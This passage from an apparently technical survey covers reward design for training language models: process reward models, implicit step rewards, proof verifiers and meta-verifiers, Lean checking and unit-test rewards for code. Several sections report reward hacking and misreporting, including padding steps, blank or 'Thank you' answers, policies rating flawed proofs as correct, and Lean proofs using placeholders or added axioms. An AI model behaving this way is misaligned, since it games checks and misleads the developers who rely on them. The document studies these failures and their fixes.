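| Prompted language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Of the three process reward models, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest training examples. It was the worst at choosing among candidate answers, although the differences there were small. None of the three models chose better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

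The two tests can disagree because a policy often reaches the right answer by faulty steps. A PRM that detects the fault gives the solution a low score and may lose a point for not selecting a right answer. On 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2%, and one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models, giving their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

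To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a training example only if the labels from the continuations and from a prompted model put the first error at the same step. In a trial, this filter removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest found errors as well as one trained on all the prompted model's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose right answers 67.6% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to find errors, so a strong general model was already better at judging steps than these specialised networks. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of their PRMs in reinforcement learning.

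### Rewarding progress

If the chance of success is what continuations measure, a reward can use the change in that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define a step's progress as

A = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

where Q is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. In the coat example, the faulty subtraction lowers the estimate from 0.875 to 0.25, a progress of −0.625, so the penalty falls on the step that contains the mistake. Repeating the question earns nothing, because it leaves the chance of success unchanged. If the reward were Q itself, as estimated with a very capable model, the same repetition would score highly. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

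Their full reward for a step is

Q_π + αA_μ

Here Q_π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A_μ is progress measured with a different model, called the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. The prover has to differ from the policy because standard training on outcomes already uses progress measured with the policy, so adding it again would change nothing.

A prover can be too weak or too strong. For example, a prover might make K attempts and succeed if any of them is right. If a step raises each attempt's chance of success from 10% to 20%, the prover's success rate rises from 34% to 59% with K = 4, which is a clear signal. With K = 32, it rises only from 97% to just under 100%, because the prover would probably have succeeded without the step.

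Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict progress and used it in reinforcement learning on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policies learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies. Progress can be positive even in a failed attempt, so training can reinforce good early steps in a solution that the policy didn't complete. Setlur and colleagues report that their policies solved hard problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts.

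### Step rewards without step labels

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, needs only outcome labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a 2024 paper whose method trains a language model π_θ as an outcome reward model but defines its score by comparison with a reference model π_ref. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) gives the formula for a response y:

r(y) = β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

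Training raises this score for right responses and lowers it for wrong ones. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score splits into one reward per token. If π_θ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and π_ref gives it 0.3, the token's reward is β log 2, or 0.69β. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is −1.39β. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

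According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps deriving these rewards from outcome labels while the policy trains, and combines them with the outcome reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that PRIME updates the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. This addresses the problem Wang and colleagues had with a fixed PRM falling behind an improving policy.

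It is doubtful whether these rewards identify faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs built by the implicit method, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that adding step labels to the training data brought no improvement. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

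PRIME also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this restriction by using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the reward model to comparisons between whole attempts.

### Adding up the steps or taking the worst

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. Like other neural reward models, they could be exploited by the model being trained and required extra computation. The paper also reports that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and that their correctness was hard to judge because automatic labels were poor and human labelling didn't scale. It acknowledges, however, that PRMs help to rank finished answers.

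In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced much of the exploitation to the way training combines step rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. For example, three steps that earn 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5 have a total of 1.0. If the policy adds three harmless restatements of the problem at 0.8 each, the total rises to 3.4, although the error is still there and the lowest step reward is still −0.5.

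Their method, PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's reward, and later steps receive 0:

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if step t is the worst step or comes before it

G_t = 0 if step t comes after the worst step

Selection among finished answers often uses the minimum too, so this makes training consistent with selection. Another way to prevent padding is to reward each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total, but a policy could then gain by writing fewer steps.

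Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 on five mathematics tests before reinforcement learning. When step rewards were summed, training collapsed at update 25 and the average fell to about 30. The policy had learned to write opening "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. When the minimum step reward replaced the sum, the average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a rule that checked answers. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates as runs that used the rule to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

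Using the minimum step score delayed exploitation of the process reward model (PRM) but did not prevent it. Around update 270, the policy trained on step scores alone began to produce blank responses or ones such as "Thank you." The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step with no information about whether more text follows, so it gave these responses high rewards.

Adding answer checks for 800 of the roughly 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one test, AMC23, where the score was 82.5, against 60.0 for either reward alone. On the other four tests the average was 46.0, against about 45.3 for the rule. On two other Qwen models, the mixture led the rule by about 3.5 points on the same four tests. Training with the mixture could still fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in one run, training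 collapsed within five updates after the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct. The PRM did not detect them because its training data contained no such repetition.

### Step rewards in 2026

Recent methods mostly use step scores to supplement a check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a process reward model (PRM) as the main reward because policies exploit its systematic errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. *PRPO* (2026) rescales the PRM's scores within each response, then shifts the values of all the response's tokens up or down together according to the outcome.

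An exception is *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models to reason about video. Step rewards alone gave an average score of 59.72 on four tests, compared with 57.91 when the outcome reward was added. These step rewards are harder to exploit than a PRM's because they come from fresh continuations whose answers a program checks against the key. The method still needed a capped bonus for writing more steps and a penalty for solutions with too few steps or shallow ones. Generating the continuations also takes a lot of compute. With eight per step, a six-step attempt requires 48 continuations.

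*LeanPRM* (2026) derives step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader, by contrast, gives one mark to a whole proof. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRMs that model how steps depend on one another, for example by estimating where a solution first becomes invalid. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a PRM by how well the policy it trains performs, which neither of the Qwen team's tests measured.

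DeepSeek's difficulty in defining a step matters less when a model works through separate searches or other actions. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a model to answer medical questions by searching for evidence, and a judge scores each step against the criteria that apply to it. For example, once the model has retrieved some evidence, the judge considers how well the model appraises and applies it. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a generative PRM to check whether each step is logical and supported by retrieved passages. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 used step rewards, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it is believed to have done so.

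*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the process reward model with code, arguing that a learned judge of steps can again be exploited in ways that rule-based rewards had prevented. Each operation in a solution has declared input and output types, and a program checks that the step matches them. This method needs no step labels, but a step can have the right types and still be a poor choice.

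## Rewards for mathematical proofs

The rewards described so far mostly depend on a known final answer, which either determines the reward or is used to label individual steps. A problem such as proving that there are infinitely many primes has no such answer. Other problems ask for both an answer and a proof, and the answer is often much easier to guess than to derive.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested models on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. GPT-5 got 65.6% of short answers right but earned only 20.0% of the marks for proofs on a second set of problems. Some of that gap may be because the proof problems were harder. However, *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness within a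 single contest. Gemini 3 Pro could find correct final answers at IMO 2025, but errors and gaps in its arguments left it with 13 of 42 marks. Convincing but wrong AI-written arguments are also common in research mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind review of 200 AI-written solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

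Developers have either trained models to find faults in ordinary written proofs or required proofs in a formal language that a program can check.

### Training a verifier on expert marks

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language and learns from a trained verifier. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads and team selection tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. A proof that cited a published result could get 1 only if it also proved that result.

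The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

For a proof that the experts marked 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 if it also gives 0, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 0 if it gives 1. If the response does not follow the required layout, the reward is 0 regardless of the score. Fixed code computes this reward from the experts' marks. The scores that the trained verifier later gives to new proofs are learned rewards.

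This formula has a loophole because it ignores the faults that the verifier describes. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step four. A verifier could miss this error, flag the valid second step instead, and still earn the full reward for giving the proof a score of 0. Anyone who used its report to repair the proof would change the wrong step.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that grades the verifier's analysis. Experts marked a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those marks. The verifier's reward then became

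R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark. Because the terms multiply, a correct score backed by invented faults earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, and the verifier had trained to please it, so the figures are weaker evidence than fresh expert marks would be.

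### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's score could now serve as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. But when Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76R_Y + 0.24R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

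R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score now compares the policy's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, and R_meta is the quality of the policy's analysis. If the format and the analysis are perfect, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
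| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

A flawed proof receives a reward of 0 if the policy rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the policy reports its faults. A correct proof that the policy rates as correct receives 1. The policy therefore gains a little by reporting a fault and much more by fixing it before it answers.

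The reward favors honesty only if the verifier detects the flaw. If the verifier wrongly scores a flawed proof 1, a policy that claims the proof is perfect receives the full reward, while a policy that correctly reports a fatal error receives 0.76.

### Labels without annotators

As the policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Expert marking is slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that report several times, and the fault is confirmed if most of the assessments agree that it is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining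 proofs or send them to experts.

This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The automatic procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

If every analysis misses a fault, the proof still gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept similar errors. If each analysis had a 10% chance of detecting a fault, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would all miss it 53% of the time.

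### Who judged the results

Mathematical experts assessed the contest proofs that the finished model produced with its large-scale search. They found that it had solved 5 of the 6 problems at IMO 2025 and 4 of 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also marked its work on IMO-ProofBench, a collection of 60 problems by Luong and colleagues. A different panel scored the rival models on that benchmark, so small differences between their scores and its score mean little.

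DeepSeek used its own verifier to score the proofs in the other tests, including one that measured the gains from repeated revision on problems shortlisted for IMO 2024. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national school contest, the verifier rated DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. This comparison gives DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage, because it was trained to satisfy this kind of verifier and the others were not. The expert marks are much better evidence that training with the learned reward taught the model to write valid proofs.

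### Proof checkers as graders

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs as code. Users build a proof from tactics, commands that transform what remains to be proved. A core program called the kernel then checks every logical step. Such a checker can provide a rule-based reward for a proof with no final answer.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean to train AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic until the proof is complete or time runs out, so a 12-tactic proof scores −12 and a 20-tactic proof scores −20. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the longest branch counts. Branches of 3 and 7 tactics score −7 instead of −10, which encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar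 difficulty. A neural network estimates these scores to guide the search, but a proof counts as complete only if Lean verifies it.

People have written few formal problems, so to train AlphaProof, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even if many translations were wrong, AlphaProof could still learn from them, because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, if a translation drops the condition that a number is positive, the resulting statement may be false, and AlphaProof can practice by disproving it.

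For IMO 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, each after two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem. Together with a geometry system's solution to the remaining problem, this earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

Later systems have performed much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs of 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of a held-out part of that collection, using 500 chip-days of computing per problem. Eureka runs a general-purpose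 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without further training. It uses Lean's error messages to guide its search for proofs, but Lean supplies no training reward.

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. The policy could use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, weaken the theorem, or assume the conclusion as a new axiom. Eureka uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition it relies on are unchanged, rejects placeholders and non-standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

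The result of such a check is all or nothing, which is a problem when every attempt in a group fails. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses this for proofs about programs by giving credit for each condition that the checker confirms. On tasks that required writing new code, this reward led to 93.5% success, compared with 71.0% for an all-or-nothing reward. On tasks that required repairing existing annotations, the rates were 76.7% and 75.2%, respectively.

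### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, on formal versions of 353 open Erdős problems. It solved nine. For two of these, the original wording was ambiguous, and the system first proved versions that used the wrong notion of density, a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains. It proved the intended versions after the researchers corrected the formal statements. The system also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then said he had meant complex-valued ones.

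Experts can compare each statement with its source, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did after every Erdős solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the second author reviewed every machine-translated statement. Some of this checking can be automated. Before AlphaProof Nexus attempted conjectures about number sequences, it had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. A faulty definition of the Fibonacci numbers would probably fail this test, but a definition can match the early terms and differ later. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Theo, a system that tests proposed definitions by proving auxiliary lemmas about them.

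Formal proof also depends on existing definitions. On a collection of problems about random processes, Eureka proved 111 of the 114 statements that used existing or shared definitions. It proved only 243 of the 336 statements that involved objects missing from Lean's main mathematics library. These statements had to include those objects' properties as assumptions.

Researchers may still need a model's judgment when a long search has not produced a complete proof. AlphaProof Nexus used a cheaper language model, prompted rather than trained for the task, to rank unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. A bad ranking could misdirect the search, but Lean would still not accept a false proof. Ranking accurately could be hard because the unfinished proofs often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma or relied on published results that did not exist.

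### How well graders agree with experts

Researchers usually judge proof graders against expert marks, but experts disagree with each other. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several people grade answers to 18 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was wrong. Some disagreements arose because one grader did not know of a theorem the model cited. DeepSeek requires a solution to prove whatever it cites, which avoids this problem but would penalise research papers that properly build on earlier work.

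Luong and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between this grader's ratings and human judgments, but notes that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. A high correlation is enough to rank models, but a training reward must score individual proofs correctly, including the unusual ones that a policy discovers.

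*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested prompted models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong work, 1 − a − b, would be 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for Claude, both far below the 0.88 in the earlier example of an answer checker. However, the researchers chose proofs on which another model's verdicts varied, so the graders would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

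The models also gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, the loophole DeepSeek found in training. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

### Pessimistic verification

Pessimistic verification checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds a fault. A majority vote, by contrast, can overrule the only check that found a subtle error. If each of eight independent checks has a 30% chance of finding the fault in a proof, a majority will find it only about 6% of the time, but at least one check will find it 94% of the time. However, adding checks also makes it more likely that a correct proof will be rejected. If each check rejects a correct proof 2% of the time, eight checks together reject it 15% of the time.

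Huang and colleagues tested three ways of checking a proof multiple times. The simple version checks the whole proof repeatedly, and the vertical version checks a different passage each time. The progressive version checks the whole proof first, then its halves and quarters, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. On 1,000 proofs from Luong and colleagues, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the fully correct proofs and rejected about 66% of the rest. The progressive version, with up to seven checks, accepted 85.0% of the fully correct proofs and rejected 81.6% of the rest.

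Mistakes in the expert marks explain some of the apparent errors on correct proofs. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and two of the rejections were groundless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 rejections were groundless. The method therefore needs a model that rarely reports errors that aren't there, and DeepSeek uses its meta-verifier to train for this.

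Better checking also improved a model's proofs. When Gemini 3 Pro revised its IMO 2025 solutions using the progressive checks, its score rose from 13 to 22 of 42 points. Twelve repeated checks of the whole proof raised it only to 17 and used more computing. These differences are only suggestive because the test had six problems. Huang and colleagues left the use of pessimistic verification in training to future work.

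### Training better proof graders

Kong and colleagues combined several of these ideas. They used GRPO to train Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations. A prompted model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the meta-verifier, comparing each analysis with the expert's. Its marks agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, though its task is easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which sees no expert analysis. The results below come from 94 held-out proofs. The fourth, fifth and sixth rows each add one change to the row above, and the last row gives GPT-5.5 for comparison.

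| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Gap, 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Trained with a reward for the explanation too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 0.38 |
| More expert annotations of difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 0.37 |
| About 1,200 repaired, correct proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 0.58 |
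| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5, only prompted | 63.2 | 80.0 | 0.43 |

The repaired proofs produced the largest gain. Most of the difficult proofs chosen for annotation were wrong, so the grader had learned to reject too many proofs. Adding correct ones fixed this bias.

The errors of the eight checks are far from independent. If each check had erred independently at the rates in the row above, the eight together would have rejected nearly every invalid proof and accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. Both rates changed much less, because the grader tends to repeat its verdict on a given proof. Repeating a check therefore helps less against a fault that the model consistently overlooks.

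Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for expert labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) labels proofs by agreement among several language models and has people audit the results, which cuts annotation work more than twelvefold. *LeanPRM* labels a proof correct only if its Lean version compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones, so the label still relies partly on a model's judgment.

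A grader also has to be fast enough to score every rollout. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model trained with GRPO, using rewards from GPT-OSS-20B, a general model prompted with marking criteria. Its developers compared several graders, instructions and reasoning budgets, and chose this smaller grader for its speed. Speed matters more with pessimistic verification, because checking each proof in a group of 16 eight times would require 128 gradings per problem.

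## Rewards for writing code

A computer can score a program by running it and checking the output, so a code reward doesn't need a judge to read the solution. The reward usually comes from unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained on feedback from running code.

### From test results to a reward

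The grader extracts the program from the policy's response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. It feeds the program each test's input and compares the output with the expected one. The program fails a test if it crashes or exceeds the time or memory limit. Some problems have several valid outputs, such as different shortest routes through a maze, and need a separate program called a checker to decide whether an output is acceptable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote checkers for the contest problems in their collection, *CodeContests+*. The three earlier training collections in their comparison had none.

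The grader can score the results by giving credit for each test passed, or by giving 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to write code that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The ten tests are 1900, 1996, 2000, 2004, 2011, 2019, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2100, and the policy makes four attempts. GRPO's formula gives the advantage of each attempt.

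| Program | Tests passed | Partial credit | Advantage | All-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 10 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Checks only division by 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Always answers "no" | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Applies the full rule but swaps "yes" and "no" | 0 | 0 | −1.60 | 0 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the correct program twice as strongly as one that ignores the century rule. It discourages the last program most strongly, even though that program contains all the right logic and needs only two words swapped. Partial credit measures how many of the chosen cases a program handles, and most of these cases are easy.

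All-or-nothing scoring avoids this, but it gives no guidance when every attempt fails. If the first program in the table also always answered "no", all four attempts would get 0 and the problem would contribute nothing to the update. Partial credit would still produce an update, but it would give both programs that always answer "no" an advantage of 0.33, so training would reinforce code that ignores the year.

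Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, used the all-or-nothing reward to train models on short programming tasks. For repairs to existing software, *Socratic-SWE* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its grader runs the tests that failed before the repair, which should now pass, and the tests that passed before, which should still pass. The reward is

r = λ₁ × (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0) + λ₂ × (share of failing tests repaired) + λ₃ × (share of passing tests still passing)

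Suppose the reward gives a weight of 0.6 to complete success, 0.2 to the share of failing tests repaired, and 0.2 to the share of passing tests that still pass. In a project with 2 failing tests and 20 passing ones, a complete repair earns 1. A patch (a set of changes to the code) that repairs one test and breaks another earns 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29. The large weight on complete success keeps the reward for partial repairs far below 1, but a patch that changes nothing still earns 0.2 because it breaks nothing.

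Testing code repairs also takes much more computing than checking a numerical answer, because each attempt needs its own copy of the project and the software it depends on. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Qwen3-Coder's developers trained it across 20,000 such environments in parallel. The same survey describes DeepSWE, a model rewarded only for verified completion of the task.

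### Where tests come from

Contest websites such as Codeforces publish their problems but not their tests, so anyone building a training set from these problems has to make new tests. CodeContests, a widely used collection, includes many tests made by mutation, which alters and recombines existing inputs. The mutated inputs often break the rules of the problem. For example, a problem might be to find an order for completing tasks that depend on each other, with a guarantee that the dependencies never form a loop. If a mutated test contains a loop, no valid order exists, and a correct program can fail the test.

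A language model can read the rules, but any test inputs it writes itself have to be short. Wang and colleagues point out that it can't write out a network with a million nodes. Without large inputs, a program that is logically correct but far too slow for the contest will pass the tests.

One way to create tests for programming problems is to have a language-model agent write a program that generates inputs, including large and tricky ones. A second agent writes a program that checks each input against the problem's rules, and the first agent uses any reported violations to revise its generator. Running a known correct solution on the inputs then produces the expected outputs. Invalid tests can still get through if the second agent overlooks a rule. Human problem setters also make this mistake. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect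 test.

The "known correct" solution can be wrong too. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes an attempt to generate tests for 32,500 contest problems that came with supposedly correct programs. For 6.62% of the problems, all of those programs contained errors. The attempt produced usable tests for 81.9% of them.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 existing coding questions and propose around 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a solution to each question, then deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each. The filter removes tests on which the two models disagree, but if both misread a question in the same way, the wrong tests remain and a correct program gets no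 reward.

Tests for repairs to real software usually come from the project's developers. SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, uses the tests that developers added when they fixed each bug, along with the project's older tests. The developers wrote the new tests to check one particular fix and to catch the bug if it returned, and had no reason to anticipate every other way of fixing it.

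### How often tests give the wrong verdict

*AetherCode* (2025) judges a set of tests by the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail. In the notation used earlier for answer checkers, these rates are 1 − b and 1 − a.

Wang and colleagues measured both rates using 1.72 million contest submissions with known official verdicts. Their tests were more accurate than the original CodeContests tests, especially in accepting correct programs. When they set the same minimum for both rates, twice as many problems qualified with the new tests as with the old. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each version of the same problems, and the new tests gave clearly better results.

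More tests don't guarantee a better verdict. *AetherCode* found that some older collections had many tests but also many invalid ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the roughly 100 tests for each problem in CodeContests+ were often too similar. For example, if every test of a leap-year program used a year between 2001 and 2099, a program that checks only divisibility by 4 would pass them all. The paper's method builds tests to expose the errors in faulty programs, which reduced the share of wrong programs that passed.

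Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) adds generated tests to coding problems. Before the additions, at least four of 50 sampled problems had tests that passed more than 5% of wrong programs. On one problem, the new tests caught a wrong program only by using inputs so heavy that most correct solutions ran out of time. The method therefore runs the new tests on programs known to be correct. If a small fraction of the tests rejects many of these programs, it deletes those tests and keeps the problem.

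Tests from real projects produce both kinds of error. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark did not run all the developers' tests. Running all of them lowered the systems' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points, because some patches that had passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for such errors by writing plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that reject them. It also adds tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never run.

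False rejections may be more common on the hardest problems. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people had already screened for quality. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working patches. These rates don't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 49 of the 500, or about 10%, would have tests that are too narrow.

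In a benchmark, a narrow test lowers a model's score when a solution works but doesn't match the details the test checks for. In training, the policy also learns to avoid that solution if another attempt in the group happens to match those details.

### What tests leave out

Passing tests shows only that a program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs. The code may still be unreadable, or repeat 40 lines in six places, so that anyone who later changes one copy has to find the other five. It may also be insecure. For example, a function that finds customers by name can pass every test that uses ordinary names and still expose the whole database to an attacker who enters a command instead of a name.

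Developers can turn some of these requirements into tests. A test can set a time limit to check speed, or use a hostile input to check for a known security flaw. Good design is much harder to test because there is no expected output to compare with.

Tests also can't reveal that their author misunderstood the request. Suppose a company asks for a program that removes duplicate customer records, and the test author takes "duplicate" to mean an exact copy. A program that keeps both "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address will pass, although the company wanted them merged. Developers could ask a language model with a rubric to assess readability, design or the meaning of a request, but its score would be a learned reward, with the weaknesses that running the code avoids.

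### Reward models trained on test results

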